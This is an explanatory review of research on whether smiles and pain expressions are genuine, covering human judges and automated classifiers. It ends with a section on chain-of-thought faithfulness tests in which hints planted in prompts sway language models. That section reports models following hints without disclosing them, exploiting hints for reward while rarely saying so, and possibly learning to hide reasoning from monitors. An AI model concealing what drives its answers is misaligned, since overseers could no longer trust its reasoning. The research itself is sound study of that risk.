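In a 2009 experiment, Krumhuber and Manstead compared people watching something amusing with people pretending to be amused. Ruan and colleagues report that the eye-muscle marker appeared in 70% of the genuine smiles and 83% of the deliberate ones. They also list other studies in which between 56% and 71% of posed smiles had it.

Gunnery, Hall and Ruben (2013) tested how many people can fake a Duchenne smile, in a study that Jarrett (2012) describes in *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile*. They filmed 96 students acting out situations that called for either real pleasure, such as getting a good exam grade, or fake pleasure, such as receiving an unwanted gift. The eye-muscle marker appeared in 31% of the smiles when students acted out real pleasure and 24% when they acted out fake pleasure. When the students then tried to copy a photograph of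 a Duchenne smile, 71% succeeded.

The overall rate in the role-plays, 28%, is well below 71%, so many people who can contract the muscle don't do so when they are simply told to act pleased. This may be why the muscle once seemed beyond voluntary control. Students who showed the marker in one part of the experiment tended to show it in the others, and they reported being good at putting on expressions in daily life.

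The students were acting in both halves of the role-play, so the small difference between 31% and 24% is weak evidence about real enjoyment. Jarrett also points out that nobody in the study was actually unhappy. A miserable person may find the marker harder to produce than a student in a neutral mood does. But nobody asked the students to use their eyes in the role-plays or gave them a reason to be convincing, so people with something at stake might do better.

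*A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* (Etcoff, Stock and colleagues, 2021) reports an even higher figure. In photographs of 32 patients about to receive botulinum toxin for crow's feet, 97% showed the marker when asked for their biggest natural smile. This is not an estimate for people in general, because the patients had sought treatment for wrinkles that the muscle causes, and a maximal smile is the kind most likely to include the marker.

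### Does the marker just mean a bigger smile?

Krumhuber and Manstead suggested that the marker is mostly a by-product of smiling hard. In their experiment, smiles with the marker scored 3.11 out of 5 for the strength of the mouth movement, and smiles without it scored 0.97. The figures were 3.07 and 1.77 in Frank and colleagues' initial sample, before they matched the pairs. An experiment by Gosselin and colleagues, in which people tried to move one facial muscle at a time, may explain why. Many who meant only to pull up the corners of the mouth also contracted the eye muscle, more often the harder they pulled.

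The eye-muscle marker may accompany amusement only because amused people smile harder and hard smiles contract the eye muscle. Girard, Shandar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* with 751 smiles from 136 people. The participants heard a joke, improvised a song and sang it loudly, sat near a dartboard while darts flew at it, and held a hand in ice water. After each task, they rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt. Trained coders scored how strongly the smile and eye muscles contracted in every frame of video.

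When Girard and colleagues did not account for mouth movement, an eye-muscle contraction one standard deviation stronger went with amusement 0.22 standard deviations higher. When they compared smiles with equally strong mouth movements, the figure fell 64% to 0.08 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When they instead predicted eye contraction from amusement, accounting for mouth movement reduced the association by 79%, from 0.24 to 0.05. The strength of the mouth movement was a strong predictor of the eye contraction, at 0.63.

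Someone who sees only the upper half of a face can still learn something from the marker, because it indicates how strong the smile is. Among strong smiles, a stronger eye contraction also went with slightly more amusement. The ratings were crude, since a person might smile once at the absurdity of having to sing and again out of embarrassment, and a single rating had to cover both. This would weaken the apparent connection between amusement and either muscle, but it doesn't explain why the connection was stronger for the mouth than for the eyes.

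Girard, Cohn, Yin and Morency published a second paper in 2021, with judges as well as smilers, which Spice (2021) describes in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All*. The Duchenne hypothesis combines several claims, and they did not all fare equally well:

- *People who feel positive emotion show the marker when they smile.* This held up. The marker was present in 90% of smiles that occurred when people reported positive emotion.
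- *People who don't feel it smile without the marker.* This failed, because the marker was also present in 80% of smiles that occurred when people reported none.
- *The marker reveals something that the strength of the smile does not.* This found little support. Girard concluded that Duchenne smiles seem to be related to intensity and do not indicate whether a person is happy.
- *Observers take the marker as a sign of positive emotion.* This held up. Judges tended to guess that people with smiling eyes felt better.

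The marker appears in 90% of happy smiles and 80% of smiles without positive emotion, so seeing it helps an observer little. Among 200 smiles, half of them happy, it would appear in 90 of the happy ones and 80 of the others. A smile with the marker would therefore have a 53% chance (90 in 170) of being happy, compared with 50% if the observer hadn't looked at the eyes. A missing marker is more informative, since only 10 of the 30 smiles without it would be happy, but few smiles lack it.

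### What defenders of the marker can still claim

The strongest evidence for the marker comes from a check that Ruan and colleagues ran on the videos for their training experiment. They had 40 smiles from people watching funny clips and 40 from people posing as realistic a smile as they could. The marker was present in 92.5% of the spontaneous smiles and 17.5% of the posed ones. The strength of the smiles cannot explain this difference, because the mouth movements were about equally strong in both groups (4.13 and 3.93 out of 5).

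The table compares the four results. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of a judge who calls a smile genuine if it has the marker and fake if it doesn't.

| Comparison | Marker in the first kind | Marker in the second kind | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amused or pretending to be (Krumhuber and Manstead) | 70% | 83% | 43.5% |
| Acting pleased or acting out fake pleasure (Gunnery, Hall and Ruben) | 31% | 24% | 53.5% |
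| Reporting positive emotion or none (Girard, Cohn, Yin and Morency) | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Watching funny clips or posing (Ruan and colleagues) | 92.5% | 17.5% | 87.5% |

Some of the disagreement arises because the rows compare different things. The third row contains only spontaneous smiles, so it concerns whether the person felt good, while the fourth concerns whether the person was posing. A marker could be good at detecting one and bad at detecting the other, for example if an embarrassed person's spontaneous smile uses the same muscles as an amused person's. But the first and fourth rows both compare amused people with people who were posing, and their results conflict. Ruan and colleagues counted the marker only when it was stronger than a trace, which may account for part of the difference. It seems safest to conclude that the marker can work very well in one set of recordings and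 fail in another, and that nobody can predict which.

In *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, Sheldon and colleagues (2021) argue that the Duchenne smile evolved to show others that a person is generally happy, and so a good partner for cooperation. The signal is honest, they say, because the smile expresses felt emotion and is therefore difficult for unhappy people to produce.

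Krumhuber and Kappas replied in *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*. They separated three hypotheses about what the smile signals: the presence of positive emotion, its intensity, and a lasting positive mood. They reexamined the studies that Sheldon and colleagues had cited for each and judged most of the findings inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. They would rather study how the smile affects other people than what it expresses.

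Krumhuber and Kappas also write that no single article would support the idea that Duchenne smiles function *solely* as indicators of positive feeling. That standard is demanding, since a signal can be informative on average even if people sometimes fake it. The 80% figure is a bigger problem for Sheldon and colleagues, because people who reported no positive emotion during tasks involving fear, pain, embarrassment or a joke still produced the marker in most of their smiles, apparently without difficulty.

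The claim about lasting mood is harder to dismiss, since none of the experiments above followed people over time. Cheerful people may well show more Duchenne smiles over a year. To support the theory, researchers would have to show that this isn't just because cheerful people smile harder, or because some people control their faces better, as the students in Gunnery, Hall and Ruben's study seemed to.

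Darwin had an older and more modest idea, proposing that eye constriction marks strong emotion in infants whether they are smiling or crying (Mattson, Cohn and colleagues, 2013, *Darwin's Duchenne*). On that view, a viewer could tell from the eyes how strong a feeling is, but would need the rest of the face to tell which feeling it is.

### Observers trust the marker

A meta-analysis that Ruan and colleagues cite combined experiments in which people rated smiles with and without the marker. Overall, raters found Duchenne smiles more authentic and the people making them more attractive and trustworthy. The difference was larger in videos than in photographs, and when the smiles had arisen naturally. It was also larger when researchers had not matched the smiles for the strength of the mouth movement, so part of the marker's apparent effect is probably a response to a bigger smile.

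Etcoff and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the eyes. A month after their treatment, the botulinum patients gave their biggest natural smile again. The toxin had weakened the outer eye muscle, and the share who showed the marker fell from 97% to 19%, while the mouth movements stayed equally strong. The 393 people recruited online to rate the photographs scored the later smiles as 0.30 points less "felt" and 0.25 points less spontaneous on a scale from 0 to 10.

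These differences are small, though Etcoff and colleagues suggest they might be larger for weaker smiles. More importantly, every smile in the experiment was posed, so the marker misled raters when they judged the earlier photographs to be more spontaneous.

Like opinions about laughter, these ratings show what people believe, not whether they are right. The meta-analysis can be correct about observers even if the marker is a poor sign of enjoyment. The judges in the 2021 study, for example, trusted a feature that barely distinguished people who felt good from people who did not.

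Children seem to rely on the marker less selectively than adults do. In *Differences Between Children and Adults in the Recognition of Enjoyment Smiles*, Del Giudice and Colle showed pictures to 80 eight-year-olds and 80 adults. The children went by how strongly the mouth and eyes moved, and made little distinction between the marker and a similar narrowing of the eyes by the eyelids, which is under voluntary control. Adults were better at telling the two apart. People may therefore learn to look for the marker as they grow up, whether or not it is a reliable sign of enjoyment.

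### How well people judge smiles, and what changes it

Ruan and colleagues report that people's accuracy at judging whether a smile is genuine is about 55% in some studies and closer to 70% in others, with large differences between individuals. The range is hard to interpret because the studies do not all define a genuine smile the same way. When studies use the eye-muscle marker to label smiles as genuine, people who look at the eyes have an advantage. In one such study, Chinese speakers who said the eyes were most useful scored 71% and those who preferred the mouth scored 63%, but this does not show that the eyes are the better place to look for enjoyment.

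A photograph leaves out how a smile begins and ends. *Recognizing Genuine From Posed Facial Expressions* (Lander and Butcher, 2020) describes an experiment in which people distinguished real from posed amusement, surprise, disgust and fear better in moving clips than in still images. Another study found the same for surprise. People can still recognize some genuine expressions in photographs. Both adults and children could do so for happiness, but not for fear.

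Nearly all of these experiments use strangers' faces, although people more often wonder about the smiles of friends and relatives. Lander and Butcher suggest that a friend may have a lopsided smile that appears only when the friend is really amused. Some studies find that people judge genuine expressions better when they know the person. Others find that familiarity makes children, and people with schizophrenia, worse at recognizing expressions. Students did much better when they saw the same woman smile twice, which suggests that even very brief acquaintance with a face can help, at least with spotting the marker.

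*Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* describes an experiment in which Manera and colleagues tracked people's gaze as they judged smiles. People looked longer at the eyes than at the mouth, especially when the muscles around the eyes were active. But differences in where they looked did not explain why some people judged smiles more accurately than others. The analysis combined accuracy for all types of smile, so it could have missed an effect on one type.

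Ruan and colleagues tried to improve people's judgments by telling them what to look for. They assigned 68 students in China to two groups and showed each student 40 smiles, half from people watching funny clips and half posed. The students rated each smile from extremely posed to extremely genuine and received no feedback. They averaged 66%, with no significant difference between the groups.

One group then learned that genuine smiles involve a contraction around the eyes and sometimes crow's feet. The other learned that in genuine smiles the lips take longer to move into and out of the smile and hold it longer. Both groups then judged 40 new smiles. The mouth group scored 78.3% and the eye group 60.6%, though it is unclear from the data whether the eye group's decline was real or due to chance.

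This result is surprising because the advice about the eyes was good. In these same videos, the marker appeared in 92.5% of the genuine smiles and 17.5% of the posed ones, so anyone who could see it reliably would have scored 87.5%. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the students could not detect the contraction well enough to use it. A cue can therefore be highly informative in a set of recordings without helping the people who watch them.

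The mouth group may have done well partly because of how the clips were made. Each clip began and ended with a roughly neutral face, so a longer smile generally meant a longer clip. In earlier research that Ruan and colleagues cite, genuine smiles lasted 5.00 seconds on average and posed ones 3.09. A student who had heard that genuine smiles last longer could have done well just by noticing the length of each clip. The students also saw no smiles from a different source after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice would help them judge a colleague's polite smile, which can be held for much longer.

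## What computers find in the timing of facial movement

People judged smiles better after they learned to watch how the mouth moved over time. Software can track that movement in every frame. On recordings like the ones it was trained on, it often tells posed expressions from spontaneous ones with at least 85% accuracy. But when Kawulok, Nalepa and colleagues tested smile classifiers on recordings from a different source, accuracy fell to 75% or less (*Dynamics of facial actions for assessing smile genuineness*, 2021).

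### From video to numbers

These systems mostly work in two stages. The first estimates how strongly each part of the face is moving. It uses the Facial Action Coding System, in which Ekman and Friesen broke expressions into 46 component movements, such as lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the lips. People can do this coding by eye, but it is slow. Littlewort, Bartlett and Lee (2009), in *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions Displayed During Posed and Genuine Pain*, report that training takes over 100 hours and coding takes about two hours for each minute of video.

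The result is a curve for each movement that shows its strength from frame to frame. For a smile, the curve rises during the *onset*, stays near its peak during the *apex* and falls during the *offset*. To measure speed, Kawulok's team fit a straight line to a short stretch of the curve and take its slope:

δ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(vᵢ − v̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Here v is the strength of the movement, t is time, and the bars mark averages over the stretch. If the strength climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 in 160 milliseconds, the slope is 2.5 units per second. Sliding this window along the curve gives the speed at each moment.

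They also compare movements with each other, for example by measuring the delay between when the cheeks rise fastest and when the lips do. They have about 4,800 numbers for each smile before they discard the less useful ones. The second stage is a classifier, which looks for a boundary in those numbers between smiles labelled posed and those labelled spontaneous.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*, used a much shorter list. They tracked the lip corners in UvA-NEMO, a database of 597 spontaneous and 643 posed smiles from 400 people aged 8 to 76.

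| Feature | Measurement | Spontaneous smiles compared with posed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Length of the onset, apex and offset | Longer in all three |
| Speed | Movement per frame during the onset and offset | Slower |
| Regularity of the whole smile | Number of peaks per second | Fewer peaks |
| Steadiness of the apex | Standard deviation of the lip position | Less steady |
| Symmetry of movement | Correlation between the left and right lip corners | Less symmetrical |
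| Symmetry of timing | Delay between the two sides at the start | More symmetrical |

Whether spontaneous smiles are more regular or more symmetrical depends on the formula. In spontaneous smiles, the two sides of the mouth started moving closer to the same time, but then moved less in parallel. The number of peaks per second, which is used to measure regularity, also depends on how long a smile lasts. A smile with two peaks has one peak per second if it lasts two seconds and half a peak per second if it lasts four, so spontaneous smiles could seem more regular only because they last longer.

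### Real and faked pain

The best-known results come from Littlewort and her coauthors, who studied pain by filming 26 students, each with a forearm in water for a minute at a time. In the first minute, the water was at 20°C and the students had nothing to act out. In the second, the water was still at 20°C, but the students tried to convince an expert that they were in pain. In the third, water at 3°C caused them real pain.

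The students moved their faces more when they faked pain than when they felt it. The clearest difference was in the brow. Nine of the 26 students lowered it significantly more while faking, and none lowered it significantly more in real pain. A trained coder who went through about 15 seconds of each recording by hand found the same difference.

To test whether software could use such differences on a new person, the researchers trained a classifier on 25 students and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every student. An early version used summaries such as the median and maximum strength of each movement, and had an AUROC of 0.72. A later version split each movement into separate bursts and added up the strength over each burst, so it could distinguish a long, weak frown from a short, strong one. Given two recordings, one of them faked, this version picked the faked one 88%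 of the time, which would be 23 of 26 pairs if there was one pair per student.

The improvement suggests that the length and number of movements carry information that their strength alone does not. But an AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to choosing correctly between two recordings 72% of the time, so the improvement amounts to about four students. The researchers also tried several kinds of classifier on the same 26 people, and picking the best of them on so small a group tends to overstate its performance.

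Bartlett, Littlewort, Frank and Lee published a second experiment in 2014. Their abstract, reprinted in Discover Magazine's *How to tell if someone is really in pain or just faking*, reports that untrained people did no better than chance at telling real pain from faked pain, while trained people reached 55% accuracy and the computer system 85%. According to the University at Buffalo's *OUCH! Computer system spots fake expressions of pain better than people* (2014), 205 observers took part in two experiments, and the real pain again came from ice water.

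The pain researcher Katja Wiech describes the procedure in IASP's *Decoding Fake Pain*. Observers first judged clips one at a time and scored 51%. They were then trained on pairs of clips of the same person and learned which one was faked. This raised their accuracy to 54%, by her account. The computer system learned from examples what muscle activity was typical of real and faked pain, then compared further videos with those patterns.

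Mueller explains in *Computers See Through Faked Expressions of Pain Better Than People* that people faking pain mostly contract the same muscles as people who feel it, so no single muscle distinguished the two groups. The most informative feature was how the mouth opened and closed, because fakers opened their mouths too regularly and with too little variation.

The 2014 abstract attributes the system's success to the separate nerve pathways for spontaneous and deliberate expressions. But the 2009 paper described deliberate movements as less smooth and more variable than spontaneous ones. Both descriptions could be true, since someone might make jerky movements at even intervals, but the theory hardly predicts that fakers will be too regular. A simpler explanation is that someone who has to look pained for a whole minute, with nothing hurting, may fill the time by grimacing every few seconds.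 In that case the system detected a regular pattern that might not appear when a patient fakes a single wince while standing up.

Another doubt about the 2009 study is that every student faked pain before feeling it, so anything else that changed between the second minute and the third, such as getting used to the camera, could also have helped the classifier. The researchers recorded a second group in the opposite order, but left it out of the analysis because faking a pain one has just felt is a fundamentally different task. That task is also closer to what many malingerers do, since people who exaggerate back pain have usually had back pain themselves.

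### Smile classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar recordings

Cohn and Schmidt (2004) built one of the earliest smile classifiers, which measured how far the lips moved during the onset of a smile and how long that movement took. According to Kawulok's team, the spontaneous smiles were smaller than the posed ones, and their size and duration were more consistently related. Guo and his coauthors report that the posed smiles also started faster. Later researchers applied the same two measurements to the UvA-NEMO smile database and classified 77% of the smiles correctly, a strong result for such a simple method.

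Kawulok and colleagues scored 85% on the same database with their thousands of measurements, testing their classifier only on people who were not in its training data. Lip-corner movement alone gave 79%, the cheek raise that defines the Duchenne marker gave 76%, and even blinking gave 66%.

Other methods have scored higher on UvA-NEMO. One that analyses skin texture in small blocks of video reached 94%. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* (Perusquía-Hernández, Ayabe-Kanamura and Suzuki, 2019) cites a neural network method that reached 97%. That method scored 86% on a different database, SPOS. Skin texture also carries information about a person's age, which seems to improve accuracy. A method based on the positions of points on the face went from 86% to 93% when its designers took age into account.

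All these figures come from training and testing within one database. Kawulok's team also trained on all of UvA-NEMO and tested on a BBC set of 20 clips, then did the reverse. They ran the same tests on their own version of the method that uses points on the face.

| Training clips | Test clips | Muscle movements | Points on the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| UvA-NEMO | UvA-NEMO, different people | 85% | 82% |
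| BBC | BBC, different clips | 90% | 80% |
| UvA-NEMO | BBC | 75% | 65% |
| BBC | UvA-NEMO | 66% | 55% |

Calling every smile in UvA-NEMO posed would score 52%, so the 55% in the bottom row is close to useless. That row is also the harshest test, because it has only 20 training clips. The row above it has plenty of training clips but only 20 test clips, so the fall from 90% to 75% is a difference of three smiles. Accuracy can drop a lot between databases, but these numbers don't give a good estimate of how much.

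A version that used only the relations between movements, such as whether two parts of the face sped up together, scored 74% on UvA-NEMO after training on the 20 BBC clips. A version that used each movement separately scored 53%. Coordination across the face may therefore be a more general sign of a spontaneous smile than the speed or size of any one movement. After training on UvA-NEMO, however, the coordination version got 14 of the 20 BBC clips right and the single-movement version got 15, so this idea needs testing on larger databases.

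The databases differ in frame rate (50 frames per second in UvA-NEMO, 25 in BBC), cameras and image size, as well as in their smiles. It is also unclear how the BBC smiles were labeled. The labels may record what each person was asked to do, or an expert may have assigned them by watching. If an expert did, part of the drop could come from the two databases defining a genuine smile differently.

Tests like this are still uncommon. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* (Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang, 2026) reviewed systems that detect pain from the face and found that most studies trained and tested their systems within a single dataset.

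### What a classifier may learn instead of authenticity

A classifier uses whatever separates the two sets of examples, and posed and spontaneous recordings usually differ in several ways at once.

Intensity is the most obvious. The students exaggerated the brow movement when they faked pain, and Cohn and Schmidt's posed smiles were larger than their spontaneous ones. Kawulok's team report that Healey and colleagues (2020) also found stronger muscle movements when people expressed a reaction intentionally. A classifier could do well on all three sets of recordings by treating big expressions as fake.

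That rule would fail on the smiles that Perusquía-Hernández and colleagues recorded. They suspected that posed smiles in other experiments had unnatural timing because people were smiling on command. So they first recorded people watching funny videos, then about half an hour later asked them to smile in the same way while looking at mildly unpleasant pictures. The participants chose when to smile and for how long, and tried to fool a future viewer about what they were watching. Electrodes at the sides of the face recorded muscle activity.

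In these recordings, the *spontaneous* smiles were stronger, by about a third at the onset, and began faster. The recordings measure muscle activity rather than visible movement, so the comparison with video is imperfect. But the direction of the difference seems to depend on how researchers get people to pose. Someone told to produce a realistic smile for the camera may exaggerate it, while someone smiling while looking at unpleasant pictures may not manage a big one.

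A classifier trained on the electrode signals matched the labels 94% of the time. The researchers tested it on people whose other smiles it had been trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would classify a stranger's smiles. Everyone also smiled spontaneously first and posed later, so a gradual change in the electrodes' contact with the skin could have helped the classifier tell the two kinds of smile apart.

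Their careful labels have limits too, because three participants had trouble saying whether their own smiles were posed, and some posed smiles turned into real ones when people noticed how absurd it was to smile at such pictures. As with laughter, observers' opinions would have made poor labels. Two outside coders agreed only slightly to moderately about which smiles were posed, with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That kappa fell to 0.13 when the participants' own labels were included. The coders agreed more on whether someone was smiling at all, with a kappa of 0.59.

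Posed expressions also tend to match the standard combination of muscle movements for each emotion more closely than spontaneous ones do. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) found this across 3,812 clips from nine databases of posed expressions and five of spontaneous ones. Software named the emotion more accurately the closer a face came to that standard. In a smaller sample, people also found posed expressions more intense, less natural and easier to recognize.

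This experiment tested whether people and software could name an emotion, not whether they could tell if it was spontaneous. But it shows a problem with relying on posed faces, as most databases of moving expressions do. Software trained on posed faces learns exaggerated expressions and then does worse on everyday ones, which are subtler and more varied. The problem may be especially bad in UvA-NEMO, because participants watched a sample video of a prototypical smile before posing their own. A classifier could score well by recognizing imitations of that kind of smile. Testing it on new people from the same database would not reveal this, because they had also watched a sample.

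Differences in recording conditions could also mislead a detector of posed expressions. In the 14 databases, clip length, the size of the face in the picture, and head rotation and movement all affected how well software recognized emotions. Each database was also either posed or spontaneous, so a detector trained on the pooled databases might distinguish cameras and rooms rather than expressions. UvA-NEMO and the 2009 pain experiment avoided this problem by recording both kinds of expression in the same controlled setting.

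Even then, the first stage of the system may not measure both kinds of expression equally well. The detectors in the 2009 pain study had an average AUROC of 0.93 for posed facial movements but 0.77 for spontaneous ones. For lowering the brow, the figures were 0.98 and 0.73. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) compared a commercial program with hand coding for 40 people in real pain from heat. Agreement was poor to moderate, and worse for older faces. A classifier built on such measurements may be responding partly to the program's errors.

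### Do machines beat people?

Computers clearly did better than people on the pain recordings, though the computer had an easier task. In the 2009 study, 170 students judged one recording at a time and scored 49%, while the machine chose between two recordings and scored 88%. In the standard signal-detection model, 88% on pairs is equivalent to about 80% on single recordings, so the difference in tasks explains only a small part of the gap.

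Practice explains more of it. The machine had labelled examples of the same task, filmed the same way, and the students had none. The 2014 experiment gave people some training and they barely improved, which suggests that practice isn't the machine's only advantage. But Littlewort and colleagues cite a study by Hill and Craig in which people became substantially better at judging pain after getting feedback on their answers. How much people can learn may depend a lot on the kind of training.

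Jeffrey Cohn, the psychologist behind the early smile classifier, pointed out in The New York Times' *Reading Pain in a Human Face* that the observers in the 2014 study were students, not pain specialists. Bartlett replied that she meant people shouldn't overestimate human perception, not that doctors and nurses judge pain inaccurately. Earlier studies give Cohn's objection limited support, since the clinicians in them were also poor at judging pain from the face.

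People may also notice more than they can report when asked directly who is faking. Zanelli, Lui and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Truth in Pain*, showed 24 women short clips of real, faked and suppressed pain. The women rated the faked expressions as more intense but thought the people in real pain were hurting more. So they had some sense of the difference without judging who was faking. The clips may have made this easier, because the researchers chose clips that three earlier raters had scored most consistently on the same two questions.

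People judge smiles in unfamiliar recordings, so the fairest comparison is with a machine tested on unfamiliar recordings too. Kawulok's main method scored 66% and 75% in such tests, against roughly 55% to 70% for people in other studies. The machine may have a small advantage, but different smiles could easily erase it. Software has no general advantage at reading faces either. In the study by Krumhuber and colleagues, people and a program developed from the one in the pain experiments both named the right emotion 65% of the time.

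An accuracy of 85% would also be too low for some of the uses the University at Buffalo suggested, such as detecting malingerers and screening job applicants. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are faking pain and the system is right about 85% of each group. It would flag 85 of the fakers, but also 135 people who were really in pain. Wiech worries most about patients who express pain in an unusual way, because a system that compares everyone with a typical pattern is likely to misclassify the same people each time.

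## Planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it

Researchers can add a hint toward one answer to a question they give a language model. If the model's answer changes to the hinted one, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers can then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Most claims that chains of thought are unfaithful rest on this test, according to Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They think researchers read too much into it.

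### The procedure

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write long chains of thought before they answer. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the question plainly and record the answer.
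2. Ask it again with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and is now the hinted one.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of the kept cases in which the model acknowledges the hint. If 150 answers out of 500 move to the hinted option and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 60 of those cases, the rate is 40%. The other 350 cases don't count, so the rate doesn't measure how easily hints sway a model, and a model that follows every hint scores 100% if it always acknowledges the hint.

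### Answers that would have changed anyway

Some answers switch to the hinted option by chance. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers even without a hint. When the hint didn't cause the switch, there is no influence for the reasoning to mention, and counting the omission as a failure makes the model look worse than it is.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, estimate the number of lucky moves from answers that move to an option nobody hinted at. A question with n options has n − 2 that are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. Let p be the share of answers that move to the hinted option and q the share that move to any of the others. If stray answers spread evenly, about q/(n − 2) would reach the hinted option by chance. The share of moves that the hint caused is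 then

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected disclosure rate is the raw rate divided by α.

Suppose that out of 1,000 four-option questions, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 40 move to one of the other two. That is about 20 random moves to each of those two, so about 20 of the moves to the hinted option were probably random as well. If 60 of the 200 chains acknowledge the hint, the raw rate is 30% and the corrected rate is 60 out of 180, or 33%. The correction is larger when a hint is weak. If only 50 answers had moved to the hinted option and 15 of those chains acknowledged the hint, the raw rate would still be 30%, but the corrected rate would be 15 out of 30, or 50%.

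When a model changes its answer by chance, the new answers aren't always spread evenly across the other options. A model that got a question wrong once may well get it right on a second try, so if the hint points to the correct answer, the correction will miss many changes that the hint didn't cause. *CRoS* (2026) describes a test designed to reduce this problem by using only hints toward wrong answers, only questions that the model first answered correctly, and open-ended questions, on which a chance match is less likely. Figures from Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, suggest how much the question format can matter. Without any hint, two kinds of small model gave a wrong answer that had been picked at random in advance on less than 10% of commonsense questions and less than 1% of open-ended math problems.

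*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) used a more thorough method, asking each question hundreds of times with and without the hint. Hints shifted the odds of the hinted answer in three small models, even when the hint came from the user's dog. Measured in log-odds, the average shift was about the same whether the model started with a 10% or a 90% chance of giving that answer. A shift of 1 on this scale would raise a 10% chance to 23% and a 50% chance to 73%. A hint can therefore influence a model without changing its answer on a particular run, and the usual test excludes those cases.

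### Disclosure rates since 2023

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on hard reasoning tasks. The prompt either suggested an answer or included worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations rarely mentioned the suggestion or the pattern.

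Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata and a snippet of grading code. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Rewarding models for correct answers made their reasoning mention hints a little more often, but the rate then levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

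Young found higher disclosure rates, from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but did not correct for chance. A model's rate had almost no linear relationship with the number of parameters it uses at a time. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies judged disclosure differently, and the model may have changed between them, but nobody knows how much each contributed to the difference.

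Models mentioned hints that involved cheating, such as a stolen answer key, more often than a professor's opinion or an answer they had supposedly given before. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a wrong answer is hard to justify without citing the hint, whereas the model can support a right answer with a valid argument.

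Users who see only the final response are much less likely to see the hint mentioned than those who can read the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but they may also leave it out because a final response is usually a short summary and nobody asked them to list what had influenced them.

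Anthropic has become less confident in the test. The test can only measure a model that sometimes follows hints, and Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model used them much less often than earlier models had. In its September 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company said it had no workable test of faithful reasoning, because the best tests relied on subtle misbehavior that it no longer regularly saw.

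Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 60 science questions each. All of them still followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. Dhoot took the rate at which each model followed a hint without disclosing it and subtracted the rate at which it chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two open-weight models to 38 for GPT-5.5. However, developers of most closed models release only a summary of the chain of thought, so GPT-5.5 may have mentioned some hints in text that only OpenAI can read.

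Dhoot also used hints that the model had to decode. One said that A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on, and that the right option was (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hint points to C. The rate at which models followed a hint without disclosing it fell close to chance, at most 5 points above it. Models that followed these hints wrote out the decoding. This replicates a finding by Emmons and colleagues, who had tested only Gemini models, and it fits the idea that a model has to write down work it can't do internally. But the models also followed these hints less often, and Dhoot points out that the experiment doesn't show whether they were unable to decode them or less inclined to use them.

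Dhoot also tested five kinds of encoded hint. The stronger models could decode some of these without writing anything down, but they mostly disclosed those hints too. No model concealed any kind of hint more than 30% of the time. Models therefore often mention a hint's influence when they don't need to. Dhoot warns that they could stop doing so if developers trained them against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

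### Three ways of scoring the same chains

In step 4 of the test, someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took the 10,276 cases where one of the 12 models had changed its answer to the hinted one, and scored the same chains of reasoning in three ways. The first method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had a panel of three language models judge any chain without a match. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

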